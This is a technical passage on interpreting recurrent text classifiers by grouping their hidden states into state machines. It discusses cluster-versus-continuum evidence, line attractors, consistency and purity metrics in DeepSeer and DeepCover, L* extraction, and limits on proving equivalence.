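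However, scores for the final prediction don't show how the prediction changed as the network read the text. They would not show, for example, that the intermediate prediction turned negative at "ugly head" and then positive again. If the earlier insults scored close to zero, the network might never have responded to them, or it might have responded and then lost the information. The scores don't distinguish these two faults, which need different repairs.

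Alice could recover some of the timing by explaining the intermediate prediction after every word, but each prediction would need a separate analysis. If her network were an LSTM, contextual decomposition would be more direct, because it already computes $\beta_t$ at every step. She could choose an insult as the phrase and see whether its contribution faded gradually or disappeared at "quarters".

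## Do hidden states form separate groups or a continuum?

An insult's contribution to the hidden state might fade a little at every word or disappear at one particular word. A trace jumps from one abstract state to the next, so it can only show a sudden change. Showing the change as sudden is accurate if the network's hidden states form separate groups. If they are spread out evenly, the grouping method has drawn the boundaries, and a gradual change will look like a sudden one at whichever word moves the hidden state across a boundary.

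The evidence for the clustering hypothesis seems mixed. When networks learn artificial languages with finite-state rules, their hidden states mostly form separate groups. Networks that classify reviews and news articles seem instead to keep running totals, which can take any value within a range.

### Kolen's objection

In the early 1990s, Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* that dividing up a continuous system can make it appear to have structure that it lacks. As Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) recount the argument in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, two almost identical hidden states can move apart exponentially fast. If a method puts both in one group, the same input will seem to lead from that group to different groups, so the diagram shows random transitions even though the network is deterministic.

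A system with one number and no input can produce this effect. Let $h$ lie between 0 and 1. Each step doubles $h$ and drops the whole-number part, so 0.3 becomes 0.6 and 0.6 becomes 0.2. If we split the range into a lower and an upper half, half of the numbers in each group lead to the lower group and half lead to the upper. The resulting diagram describes a fair coin, although nothing in the system is random. Using more groups of equal width doesn't remove the apparent randomness, because each step stretches a group to twice its width, so it always lands on at least two groups. Two starting points only 0.0001 apart can be 0.41 apart after twelve steps.

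All of this depends on small differences between hidden states growing. In a network where they shrink, nearby states move closer together and groups are stable. Small differences can also persist, as in a running total, and this case matters most for text.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested Kolen's objection on the seven Tomita languages. They trained networks from random initial hidden states, grouped the recorded states with k-means and found that the extracted machines hardly depended on the initial states. But these languages need machines with only three to six states, and a network that has learned such a language well should shrink small differences between hidden states. The experiment shows that the objection does not apply to some networks, but it provides little evidence about networks that classify text.

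### A test on 59 languages

Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, ran a much larger test. They used 59 regular languages, 54 of them randomly generated, and knew the smallest correct finite-state machine for each, which had at most 12 states. They trained 24 networks per language, two for each combination of four designs and three sizes, and analysed the 1,350 networks that were at least 80 per cent accurate. They ran the correct machine alongside each network to identify which true state each hidden state belonged to.

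Their ambiguity score measures how far a group mixes true states. Suppose there are $M$ true states, and a share $p_i$ of the hidden states in a group belongs to true state $i$. The score is the entropy of these shares, divided by its largest possible value:

$$\text{ambiguity} = \frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i \ln p_i}{\ln M}$$

A group's score is 0 if the group contains only one true state and 1 if it contains equal shares of all of them. With four true states, a group with 90 per cent of its hidden states from one and 10 per cent from another scores 0.23. Muškardin and colleagues average the scores, giving larger groups more weight, and call a clustering perfect if the average is 0.

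| Groups given to k-means | Perfect clusterings | Average ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| The true number of states | 4% | 0.40 |
| Twice as many | 15% | 0.20 |
| Four times as many | 32% | 0.07 |
| Six times as many | 47% | 0.03 |
| Eight times as many | 58% | 0.02 |

The hidden states usually contain the right information even where k-means fails to find it. A linear classifier trained with the true states as labels separated the hidden states perfectly in 91 per cent of the networks. K-means struggles because one true state often corresponds to several clumps of hidden states. Muškardin and colleagues also built networks by hand to imitate finite-state machines, and these have a separate clump for every combination of state and input symbol. Trained networks seem to do something similar, since the machines extracted from perfect clusterings had surplus states, and standard minimisation reduced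 them to the correct machines.

At eight groups per true state, DeepSeer's 40 groups would suit a task with about five true states. DeepSeer also benefits from using GRUs, which were the easiest networks to cluster. When k-means used eight times as many groups as there were true states, it clustered at least three quarters of the GRUs perfectly. Elman networks with an activation function that has no upper limit were the hardest to cluster. Across all designs, the worst clustering at this setting had an ambiguity of 0.67, and Muškardin and colleagues advise against relying on the clustering hypothesis alone in safety-critical uses.

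Mean shift, a method that searches for peaks in the density of points, gave perfect clusterings for 99 per cent of the networks when set to look for very small groups. This is one of the best results, but it is less impressive than it looks because mean shift divided about 2,500 hidden states into 391 groups on average, and in one case into more than 1,400. A group with a single member can't be ambiguous, so a fine enough clustering of any data would be perfect.

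Stronger evidence for the hypothesis is that ambiguity fell as accuracy rose during training in the three networks that Muškardin and colleagues followed, with rank correlations between −0.87 and −0.96. They also found no instability in the groups on strings of 100 to 200 symbols, provided that the network was still accurate at that length. Earlier researchers had reported that groups become unstable on long strings.

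### Why groups form

*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* offers an explanation of how training produces groups. Its main task is streaming parity, in which a network reads 0s and 1s and outputs whether the number of 1s so far is odd. A machine with two states can do this. The network had 100 units and was trained on strings of up to ten symbols. It first developed a separate hidden state for each string. Then, as the training error reached zero, hidden states began to merge. Once only a finite number were left, the network gave correct answers on strings of any length, including some with 10,000 symbols.

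In all 103,460 pairs of hidden states that merged, both states had the same correct outputs for every possible continuation. States merge because nearby hidden states give similar outputs, so if one already gives the right outputs, training can improve its neighbour by moving the neighbour closer to it. Merging also requires enough data and small initial weights. Some pairs that could have merged never did, which fits the surplus states that Muškardin and colleagues found.

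The condition for merging also suggests that groups should not form when few histories are equivalent, as in any task where one more piece of evidence can change the answer. In the toy network, for example, training probably would not merge "great" with "great great", because adding "dull" to each would give different answers. According to the parity study, a finite-state machine may be an incomplete description of networks trained on more complex or continuous data.

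### Fixed points and time constants

The rival account describes hidden states as moving continuously through space, and it begins with the places where they stop. A fixed point is a hidden state $h^*$ that the network leaves unchanged when it reads a vector of zeros instead of a word:

$$F(h^*, 0) = h^*$$

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, search for such points by starting from hidden states like those the network visits and adjusting them to minimise

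$$q(h) = \frac{1}{N} \lVert h - F(h, 0) \rVert^2$$

where $N$ is the number of units. They accept any point where $q$ is below $10^{-8}$. Some of these points may drift slightly, but too slowly to matter within one text. An input of zeros may seem artificial, but it is very close to the average word vector in their networks, and using that average gave the same results.

Close to a fixed point, a linear rule approximates the update:

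$$h_t - h^* \approx J\,(h_{t-1} - h^*) + K x_t$$

The matrix $J$ contains the rates at which the new hidden state changes with the old one, and $K$ contains the rates at which it changes with the input. This step is called linearisation. It makes the network's memory easy to measure, because the eigenvectors of $J$ are directions in which each step simply multiplies a displacement by a number, the eigenvalue $\lambda$. The time constant

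$$\tau = \frac{1}{\bigl|\ln |\lambda|\bigr|}$$

is the number of words it takes for a displacement to shrink to about 37 per cent of its original size, if $|\lambda|$ is below 1. An eigenvalue of 0.8 gives a time constant of 4.5 words, and 0.999 gives about 1,000. If $|\lambda|$ is above 1, small differences grow, as in Kolen's objection.

For the toy network, $J$ is the single number 1. A neutral word leaves any hidden value unchanged, so every value is a fixed point and evidence never fades.

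### A line for sentiment

Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained four designs of recurrent network on three collections of reviews. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, two or three principal components explained about 90 per cent of the variation in the hidden states. Roughly 500 fixed points lay along a slightly curved line. Words such as "amazing" pushed the hidden state towards one end and words such as "horrible" towards the other, while neutral words hardly moved it. This arrangement is called a line attractor, because the hidden state settles on the line when no informative input arrives and can rest anywhere along it.

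The slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 words, and the next two had about 100. Over an average Yelp review of 175 words, a displacement along the slowest direction keeps about 84 per cent of its size, while one along either of the other two keeps about 17 per cent. So the network's long-term memory is close to a single number, the running total of positive and negative words, as in the toy network.

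Nearly all the other networks gave similar results, although one plain recurrent network oscillated. Their accuracy also fits the idea that they mostly count. A bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, reached 93.4 per cent on Yelp, compared with 95.1 for the LSTM and 95.8 for the GRU. On IMDB film reviews, the bag-of-words model was more accurate than all four recurrent designs.

The linear approximation works less well as a replacement for the network. Its prediction of the next hidden state is off by about 10 per cent, and when Maheswaranathan and colleagues ran it over many words, the errors accumulated and its classifications became much worse. The approximation shows how the network stores evidence, but a developer couldn't use it to reproduce a particular mistake.

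### Negation moves the state off the line

A running total of each word's sentiment can't handle phrases like "not bad", so Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, looked for what else a GRU trained on Yelp reviews was doing. Shuffling the words of each review lowered the GRU's accuracy by about 4 per cent, which shows that it used word order.

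Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found that "not" pushes the hidden state off the line. While the state is off the line, the network responds differently to sentiment words, and the state returns over five to ten words. Two directions account for 96 per cent of the variation in these moves, with average time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 words. Negators such as "never" push the state to one side of the plane formed by these directions, and intensifiers such as "extremely" push it to the other. When they removed the two directions from the hidden state at every step, the network stopped handling phrases with negators or intensifiers correctly but continued to add up sentiment words. This is better evidence than a plot because it shows that the network uses these directions.

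These moves don't show up in the top two principal components, so a method that keeps only two or three components could discard them before grouping. DeepSeer's 20 components are more likely to include them. Even then, negation may not get a separate state in the mixture, because the hidden state leaves the line for only a few words at a time.

They also found that a sentiment word affects the output most strongly at first, and that the effect then declines over about 50 words to a lower, lasting level. An intermediate prediction taken just after an insult therefore overstates the insult's effect on the final prediction. If Alice's network behaves like this GRU, this normal decline may explain part of the return to positive after "ugly head" in her comment.

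### A tetrahedron for news topics

With more than two labels, a network needs more than one total. Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020), in *The Geometry of Integration in Text Classification RNNs*, worked out how many. Adding the same amount to every label's score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between scores matter. The average can be subtracted without losing anything:

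$$s_i' = s_i - \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} s_j$$

The new scores add up to zero, so $N - 1$ of them determine the last. Suppose an article contains two words that suggest sports, one that suggests business and none that suggest world news or technology. Its scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 become 1.25, 0.25, −0.75 and −0.75.

Aitken and colleagues found that for $N$ labels, the hidden states fill a simplex, a shape with one corner per label and $N - 1$ dimensions. This is a line segment for two labels, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. They first tested this on an artificial language with one evidence word per label and one neutral word. For up to ten labels, more than 95 per cent of the variation lay in $N - 1$ dimensions. An evidence word moved the hidden state towards its label's corner by about the same amount wherever the state started. The network predicted the label whose corner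 was closest to the final hidden state.

Networks trained on real text had less regular versions of the same shapes. AG News contains articles on four topics (world news, sports, business, and science and technology) that average 35 words. A GRU with 256 units trained on all four topics had fixed points that formed a tetrahedron. The linearised LSTM had three directions in which evidence lasted about as long as an article or longer, as the theory predicts.

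The shape also depends on the labels and the training. Because ratings of one to five stars have an order, the hidden states lay close to a plane instead of filling four dimensions. The plane's two dimensions roughly matched how positive a review was and how strongly it was worded. A heavier penalty on large weights flattened the AG News tetrahedron into a square. These changes affect how many totals the network keeps, but the totals remain continuous as long as the network can still accumulate evidence.

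In a three-topic network, hidden states drifted most slowly near the corners of the triangle, and Aitken and colleagues could not tell whether any of the points were exactly fixed. The hidden states might gather into a few groups if the network ran without input for much longer than it takes to read a 35-word article.

### Short requests lie somewhere in between

In some text classifiers, hidden states form more separate groups. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026), in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, trained small networks to sort requests to a voice assistant into seven types, such as playing music or asking about the weather. The four networks whose fixed points they list had three to five stable points instead of a continuous sheet. They also had saddle points, which attract hidden states from some directions and push them away in others. As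 a network read a sentence, its hidden state moved from the centre to one of seven outer regions. There were fewer stable points than request types, so the types can't each have their own stable point.

They measured how separate the regions were with the silhouette score. If $a$ is a point's average distance to the other points in its group and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other group, its score is

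$$\frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

The average silhouette score was between 0.72 and 0.83 for the final hidden states, but only 0.49 to 0.54 for the hidden states after every word. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues treat a score above 0.5 as a sign of high-quality clusters. That threshold is too low to rule out a continuum. For example, seven straight arms of equal length can meet at a common centre, all at right angles to one another. If points fill each arm evenly, with no gaps, and each arm counts as a group, the average score is 0.53.

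The final hidden states therefore seem to form real groups, while the paths towards them may be continuous. The paths matter more for DeepSeer because it groups the hidden states after every word.

Unbalanced data made the groups less distinct. The second dataset contained requests about air travel, 74 per cent of which concerned flights. A GRU with 64 units was 93.7 per cent accurate overall, but most of the rare types overlapped in one dense region. It recognised none of the six test requests about meals, a type with only six training examples. More distinct groups were not always classified more accurately, however. Requests about flight numbers formed a fairly distinct group, yet the network recognised only two of eight because the output layer was poorly aligned with that group. It recognised six of nine requests about aircraft, even though these overlapped with neighbouring types.

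### Why grouping a running total makes transitions ambiguous

DeepSeer represents a GRU trained on AG News as a 40-state diagram. Aitken and colleagues found that the hidden states of the same type of network, trained on the same data, form a continuous tetrahedron. The diagram is not evidence against this finding, because a Gaussian mixture with 40 components returns 40 groups whether or not there are gaps between them.

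If the hidden states do fill a tetrahedron, 40 groups divide it coarsely. The cube root of 40 is about 3.4, so groups spread evenly through three dimensions would number only three or four along each. In a sentiment network that keeps one running total, the states would lie along a line, which 40 groups could divide into 40 steps.

In the toy network's transition table, "dull" had two outcomes from the Positive group. The network is deterministic, but the group's name gives only the sign of the total, and the next sign also depends on the total's size.

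Splitting Positive into "exactly 1" and "2 or more" resolves this conflict but creates another, because "dull" moves a total of 2 to "exactly 1" but leaves a total of 3 in "2 or more". Each further split moves the conflict to a higher total. Removing it entirely would require a separate state for every total that a text can reach.

Real networks have totals that vary continuously, which makes the problem more general. Suppose a group covers a stretch of the line of width $w$, with hidden states spread evenly along it, and a word moves each of them by a smaller distance $d$. The share that leaves the group is

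$$P(\text{leave}) = \frac{d}{w}$$

The probability on the arrow therefore depends on the width of the group as well as on the network. Halving the width doubles the probability without any change to the network, as long as the new width is still larger than $d$. Kolen's objection applies here too, even though small differences persist rather than grow.

The probabilities also don't track how much evidence has accumulated. Suppose a group covers totals from 1 to 4, all equally common, so that "dull" takes the network out of the group a quarter of the time. A probabilistic machine uses the same one-in-four chance at every "dull", so after four of them it still has a probability of $(3/4)^4$, or 32 per cent, of being in the group, although the network has always left by then.

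### When the diagram is still a usable map

A diagram of a continuum can still be useful, because each abstract state shows roughly which label is ahead and by how much. The trace is also more reliable than the arrows, because DeepSeer computes it from the network's actual hidden states. If one word takes an article from a state deep in the sports region to one deep in the business region, the network really did switch from sports to business at that word.

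A step between neighbouring states means much less, because it may reflect one more sports word or only a hidden state that was already close to the boundary. Shared states are also weak evidence. "Hypocrisy" and "suck it up" followed the same three states in Alice's diagram, but on a continuum this might only mean that both moved the total by similar amounts from a similar starting point.

Gradual forgetting is the hardest fault to see. A total can decline for ten words within one abstract state and cross the boundary at the eleventh, so the eleventh word looks like the cause. This could be why Alice suspected "quarters." To notice the decline, she would need to see the label probabilities or the distance to the boundary after each word.

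It would also help to position each state in the diagram by the average label scores of its hidden states, so that readers could see which states are close together and which are far apart.

### Measurements that would tell the cases apart

The ambiguity score can't show whether a text classifier's hidden states form groups or a continuum, because nobody knows the true states. A developer can instead take two neighbouring hidden states from the recordings, continue from both with the same words, and measure the distance between them after each word. Recorded neighbours are better for this test than a hidden state and a randomly nudged copy, because differences in most directions of a 256-dimensional space fade quickly, which would make almost any network look as if it formed groups.

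Fixed points and time constants give a more detailed answer, and so does repeating the abstraction with more groups:

| Small differences | Network given neutral input | Conflicting transitions as groups are added |
|---|---|---|
| Shrink | Settles at a few separate points | Disappear at some moderate number of groups |
| Persist | Settles anywhere along a line or sheet | Become rarer but never disappear |
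| Grow | May never settle | Persist however small the groups are |

The last column requires only the tools that DeepSeer already uses. A developer could build machines with 20, 40, 80 and 160 states and count how often the same word in the same state leads to a state other than the most common next one. The count should use texts that were not used to build the machine. Otherwise, very small groups would look free of conflict for the same reason that mean shift looked perfect.

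These patterns can also occur together. In the sentiment GRU, differences between hidden states last along the line but fade in other directions, and the request classifiers have saddle points where differences grow for a few words before the hidden state settles. The time constants should therefore be compared with the length of the texts. If DeepSeer's AG News network resembles those of Aitken and colleagues, it will have three directions in which evidence lasts for 35 words or more, and its resting points will fill a tetrahedron. If a network's hidden states instead settle at a few isolated resting points within a few words, that is a good reason to treat the groups around those points as genuine states.

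## Does the state machine behave like the network?

A state diagram is useful for debugging only if it describes the network being debugged. Clear groups of hidden states don't guarantee this, because the arrows between them may be wrong. Wang and colleagues measured the match with prediction consistency. If $R(x)$ is the network's label for an input $x$ and $\mathcal{F}(x)$ is the abstracted model's label, then over $N$ inputs

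$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl[\mathcal{F}(x_i) = R(x_i)\bigr]$$

where the bracket is 1 if the labels agree and 0 if not. The correct label doesn't appear in the formula, so an abstracted model that copied all of the network's mistakes would score 100 per cent.

| Task | Number of labels | Consistency on training data | Consistency on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2 | 99.88% | 99.88% |
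| Quora questions (sincere or insincere) | 2 | 97.30% | 97.04% |
| AG News topics | 4 | 86.28% | 85.59% |

The training and test scores are close, so the groups carry over to new texts. Since consistency stops improving at about 40 states, adding more states would not bring AG News up to the level of the other two datasets.

### Two ways to run the machine

The meaning of these scores depends on how the state machine produces its label, which Wang and colleagues don't explain. The network could process the whole text, with the state machine only looking up the usual label for the abstract state reached after the last word. Or the state machine could run without the network, beginning in its start state and following its own transitions.

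The original network, rather than the state machine, almost certainly processed the text. The published algorithm returns only the principal components and the mixture model, with no transition table. DeepSeer's arrows also don't depend on the input word, so the diagram has no rule for choosing an arrow when a new word arrives and could not process a text by itself. Wang and colleagues don't mention another method in the instructions for their code. Golshanrad and Faghih (2024) state that in *DeepCover*, a later system that also groups hidden states, the original network computes every transition and output of the state machine.

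The toy network with one hidden number shows how much this matters. Take the three-state machine with Negative, Neutral and Positive, and give it every possible review made only of the words "great" and "dull". This is how often its answer matches the network's:

| Words in the review | Possible reviews | Network supplies the states | Machine runs alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 100% | 100% |
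| 4 | 16 | 100% | 75% |
| 6 | 64 | 100% | 63% |
| 8 | 256 | 100% | 56% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 100% | 53% |

When the machine runs alone, it can't record a second "great", so it loses track of the total and its errors build up. The score is perfect at every length if the network supplies the states, because the sign of the hidden number defines the three groups and the label depends only on that sign. The arrows don't affect this score, so it would still be perfect if they were all redrawn at random.

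DeepSeer's consistency scores are therefore probably evidence about its nodes, not its arrows. They suggest that the colour of the last node usually matches the network's answer. That is enough for a developer reading the trace of one sentence, but not for one using the arrows to predict how the network would handle a different sentence.

### Comparing the scores with a constant answer

A high score is easier to reach when one label dominates. Alice's training set has 100,000 comments, about 8,000 of them negative, and her network mislabels about 5,000. It must therefore label between about 3,000 and 13,000 comments negative, so a model that always output "positive" would agree with it on 87 to 97 per cent of the comments.

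The abstracted model still does much better than that. It disagrees with the network on about 120 of the 100,000 training comments, while the constant answer would disagree on at least 3,000 or so. If $c$ is the consistency and $b$ is the score of a constant answer, the share of the remaining gap that the abstraction closes is

$$\frac{c - b}{1 - b}$$

For the toxic comments, the abstraction closes at least 96 per cent of the gap between a constant answer and full agreement with the network. For AG News, a constant answer would score about 25 per cent if the network uses the four topics about equally often, and the abstraction closes about 81 per cent of the gap. AG News is still worse after this correction, but its raw score is lower partly because guessing is harder there. Wang and colleagues don't give the balance of labels for Quora, so the same correction isn't possible there.

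### Agreement on the errors being debugged

A developer mostly looks at inputs that the network got wrong, and these are a small part of the test set. Suppose the network errs on a share $e$ of the inputs, and the abstracted model's output differs from the network's on a share $d$. In the worst case, these differences are concentrated on the errors, and the abstracted model misrepresents a share $d/e$ of them, or all of them if $d$ is larger than $e$.

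| Task | Network's test errors ($e$) | Disagreements ($d$) | Errors affected at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 11% | 0.12% | 1% |
| Quora questions | 10.93% | 2.96% | 27% |
| AG News topics | 12.32% | 14.41% | 100% |

The overall agreement scores imply that the abstracted model gives the same answer as the network for nearly all the errors on toxic comments and at least 73 per cent of them on Quora. On AG News, 85.59 per cent agreement is possible even if the abstracted model disagrees with the network on every error.

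The truth for AG News is probably well short of that extreme. Disagreements would affect about one error in seven if they were as common among the errors as elsewhere. They are probably more common among the errors, because the network is more likely to misclassify a hidden state near the border between two topics, and such a state is also more likely to share a group with states that have another label.

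Golshanrad and Faghih provide some evidence for this, though from images of digits and spoken commands rather than text. They trained a decision tree to predict a recurrent network's mistakes from six features of its trace. The most useful feature, which accounted for 78 per cent of the tree's information gain, was the share of training inputs that had ended in the same abstract state with the same predicted label. A low share signalled a likely error. Whenever an abstracted model disagrees with the network, this share is at most half, because some other label is at least as common in that state.

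Developers can also compare the colour of the last word with the colour of its node in the diagram. If the colours differ, the node describes that hidden state poorly, and the developer should rely on the intermediate predictions instead. Wang and colleagues could settle the question for AG News by reporting consistency separately for the texts that the network misclassified.

### DeepCover's measures of quality

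Golshanrad and Faghih propose four scores for an extracted state machine. Let $n_{q,l}$ be the number of inputs that end in abstract state $q$ and receive the label $l$ from the network. The main score is

$$\text{Purity} = \frac{\sum_q \max_l n_{q,l}}{\sum_q \sum_l n_{q,l}}$$

If the abstracted model predicts the most common label in the last state, Purity equals prediction consistency on those inputs. Both depend only on the states where the inputs end, not on the transitions between states.

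Purity alone rewards machines with too many states. A machine with a separate state for every input would be perfectly pure. Richness therefore measures the average number of inputs that end in each state where any input ends, and Scale divides the number of such states by the number of labels. These two scores carry the same information for a given dataset. With $N$ inputs and $L$ labels,

$$\text{Richness} = \frac{N}{L \times \text{Scale}}$$

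The fourth score, Goodness, is Purity to the tenth power multiplied by Richness. The tenth power penalizes impurity heavily, reducing a Purity of 0.97 to 0.74 and a Purity of 0.5 to 0.001. But Richness grows with the number of inputs, so doubling the dataset would double Goodness without any change to the machine. Goodness is therefore useful for ranking machines on the same data, but not for comparing them across tasks.

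DeepCover groups hidden states with k-means, and Golshanrad and Faghih compared it with DeepStellar's grid:

| Network | Grid: states | Grid: Purity | DeepCover: states | DeepCover: Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, LSTM | 655 | 76% | 25 | 93% |
| Digits, GRU | 7 | 19% | 25 | 97% |
| Spoken commands, LSTM | 187,660 | 99% | 25 | 93% |
| Spoken commands, GRU | 14 | 36% | 15 | 98% |

The grid's 99 per cent is the least impressive number in the table, because its final states held only 1.4 inputs each on average and so could rarely mix labels. DeepCover does well with few states, but the comparison slightly favours it. In the experiments it reduces the hidden states with linear discriminant analysis, which chooses directions that separate the network's labels, whereas DeepStellar uses principal components, which ignore the labels. When Golshanrad and Faghih applied the same reduction to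 the grid, its Purity on the digit LSTM rose from 76 to 90 per cent, though it still needed 496 states. So much of the gain in Purity comes from using the labels, and most of the saving in states comes from k-means.

An easy experiment would be to replace DeepSeer's principal components with directions that separate the labels, which might raise consistency on AG News without adding states. But these directions might preserve the network's current prediction and discard information it needs for later ones, such as a recent "not".

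DeepCover sets a maximum distance for the groups at the edge of the training data and adds a new state to the machine for any hidden state beyond it, whereas DeepSeer's mixture forces unfamiliar hidden states into an existing group. A DeepCover trace can therefore show when the network has moved far from its training data. However, new states were a weak sign of an error, contributing only 1 per cent of the decision tree's information gain, and the probability of the whole trace contributed less than 1 per cent. On these tasks, the path through the machine added little information about errors beyond what the final state provided.

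### Extraction by queries and counterexamples

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, build a state machine that must run on its own. They use L\*, Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning a finite-state machine by asking a teacher questions, with the trained network as the teacher. The network must accept or reject each string, so the published method handles two labels.

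L\* uses two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the teacher accepts a given string, which is determined by running the network on it. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed complete machine is correct. If it isn't, the teacher must supply a counterexample, a string that the machine and the network label differently.

Suppose a network accepts strings of 0s and 1s that never contain two 0s in a row. L\* begins by asking about the empty string, "0" and "1". The network accepts all three, so L\* proposes a machine with one state that accepts everything. The teacher returns the counterexample "00". L\* now knows that a string's own label isn't enough to identify its state, so it also asks what happens when another "0" follows:

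| String so far | Label now | Label after one more "0" | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | accept | accept | A |
| 0 | accept | reject | B |
| 00 | reject | reject | C |

Three different rows mean three states. To find the arrows, L\* extends each string by one symbol and looks for a matching row. The string "01" has the row accept, accept, so the symbol 1 leads from B back to A. Both extensions of "00" have the same row as "00", so the machine never leaves C. The resulting machine is correct.

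L\* applies the stricter test that the stability score lacked, separating two strings if any continuation it has tried gives them different labels.

Membership queries are easy for a network to answer, but equivalence queries are not, because there are infinitely many strings to check. Testing random strings may take a long time to find a rare disagreement. Weiss and colleagues instead build a second machine by grouping the network's hidden states and explore it in parallel with the one that L\* proposed. The search proceeds like this:

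1. Start with all hidden states in one group.
2. Feed the network short strings, then longer ones, and record which group and which L\* state each string reaches.
3. If the network and the L\* machine label a string differently, return it as a counterexample.
4. If two strings reach the same group but different L\* states, find a continuation for which the L\* machine gives the two strings different labels, and run the network on both extended strings.
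5. If the network disagrees with the L\* machine on either one, return that string as a counterexample. If it agrees on both, the group has mixed two kinds of hidden state, so split it and begin the search again.

A support vector machine, a standard method for drawing a boundary between two sets of points, makes each split, adding one group at a time. The first split is much finer, cutting along up to ten hidden numbers, because a search with very few groups might accept a wrong state machine too early.

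Every counterexample is genuine because the network has labelled it. Every state in the final machine corresponds to a difference in the network's behaviour on real strings, so the machine can't be more complicated than the network requires. However, the search compares the L\* machine with the groups, not with the network on every string, so it may end while the machine and the network still disagree on some strings.

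Having more than two labels adds a further complication. Marzouk points out that the method relies on exactly one of the two machines being wrong when they disagree, and that both may be wrong in a less restricted setting. He attributes this to the size of the alphabet, but the argument seems to depend on the number of labels. If one machine answers "sports" and the other "business", the network may answer "world". An extension to AG News would have to allow for both machines being wrong.

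### How well the extracted machines match

Weiss and colleagues trained GRUs on nine random languages over three letters, each defined by a ten-state machine. With extraction limited to 30 seconds per network, eight of the nine machines had 10 or 11 states, and the other had 155. On average the machines agreed with their networks on at least 99.8 per cent of random strings, including strings of 1,000 letters. This is a harder test than DeepSeer's consistency score, because the machine has to make all 1,000 transitions on its own. The setting was also favourable, because the networks had learned languages that a small machine can describe.

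Brackets are harder because a finite-state machine can check them only up to a fixed depth. For two networks trained on strings with up to 11 levels of nesting, L\* learned one more level from each new counterexample. It reached eight levels before the 400-second limit, compared with two or three when random strings replaced the parallel search. Grouping the hidden states with k-means, using up to 100 groups, produced no machine that handled brackets correctly to any depth.

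The search also found mistakes in networks that looked perfect. One LSTM had learned to recognise simple email addresses and got all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings right. The search soon found three strings that the network accepted although they have no @ sign:

| String | Network | Correct answer | Time to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25.net | accept | reject | 1.6 seconds |
| 5x.nem | accept | reject | 2.3 seconds |
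| 2hs.net | accept | reject | 3.6 seconds |

In 400 seconds, random sampling found no counterexamples beyond the one the researchers had supplied. Although the GRU trained on brackets also had a perfect training score, it accepted an unbalanced string that the search found.

The email machine was a failure, with 134 states after about three minutes and accuracy close to guessing on the training strings. The extraction was still useful for debugging, because it gave a short string that reproduces each network mistake it found. DeepSeer can't find these mistakes, because it looks for buggy patterns only among training texts that the network got wrong, and this network got none wrong.

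### Why the method suits small alphabets

L\* has to ask what every symbol does in every state. If it has found $|S|$ states, the alphabet has $|\Sigma|$ symbols and it uses $|E|$ continuations to tell states apart, its table has up to

$$|S| \times (1 + |\Sigma|) \times |E|$$

entries, and each entry requires the network to read a string. Separating 40 states takes at least six continuations, because five accept-or-reject answers can distinguish only 32. With two symbols, that makes 720 entries. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, it makes 7.2 million, and each new state adds at least 180,000 more.

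Most of those strings would also be nonsense. L\* would query the network on the same few opening words followed by each word in the vocabulary, and the network's outputs for such strings may have little to do with how it handles real comments. The algorithm doesn't tolerate noise, so it would add states to reproduce each odd output. Weiss and colleagues report that extraction becomes very slow and the machines very large when a network's behaviour is complicated.

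Running totals cause a problem even with two words. If the toy network accepts a review whenever it contains "great" more often than "dull", L\* will behave much as it does on the bracket network. Each counterexample will extend L\*'s count by one step, and the algorithm will never finish.

A developer could still use the method on a small part of the vocabulary. Alice might choose ten words, including "not", two insults, two compliments and some neutral nouns, and run L\* only on strings of these words. For the toy network with the alphabet "great", "dull" and "not", the table row for any string ending in "not" would equal the row for the same string without that final "not". The arrow for "not" would therefore lead from each state back to itself, which is the fault behind "Not great". A small vocabulary would show how the network combines a few words, but it would not explain an error that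 depends on any of the thousands left out.

### Limits on proving agreement

*Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) shows that, for one general class of network, there is no algorithm for proving that a state machine and a network always agree. The results concern language models with one hidden layer and an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. These models give each string a probability instead of a label.

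The proof relies on such a network being able to simulate any computer program if its hidden numbers have unlimited precision. A one-state machine that stops with probability 1/2 at each step gives a string of $n$ letters the probability $1/2^{n+1}$. One can build a network that gives the same probabilities while a simulated program runs, but different ones once the program halts. The machine and the network are equivalent only if the program never halts. An algorithm that could always decide whether they are equivalent could therefore decide whether any given program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible. Nor can any algorithm always compute a distance between the two, since a distance of zero would mean that they are equivalent.

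If the strings are limited in length, a computer can answer the question by trying them all, but the work can grow exponentially with the limit. Without a length limit, if the network's probabilities are known to add up to 1, an algorithm can decide whether any string's probability differs between the two models by more than a chosen amount $c$. It goes through the strings until those it has checked account for at least $1 - c$ of the total probability in each model. Each remaining string then has a probability of at most $c$ in both models, so the two can't differ by more than $c$. With a length limit, even this question is NP-hard, so no algorithm can answer it quickly in every case unless P equals NP. Marzouk and de la Higuera argue that this result extends to LSTMs, GRUs and networks with limited precision.

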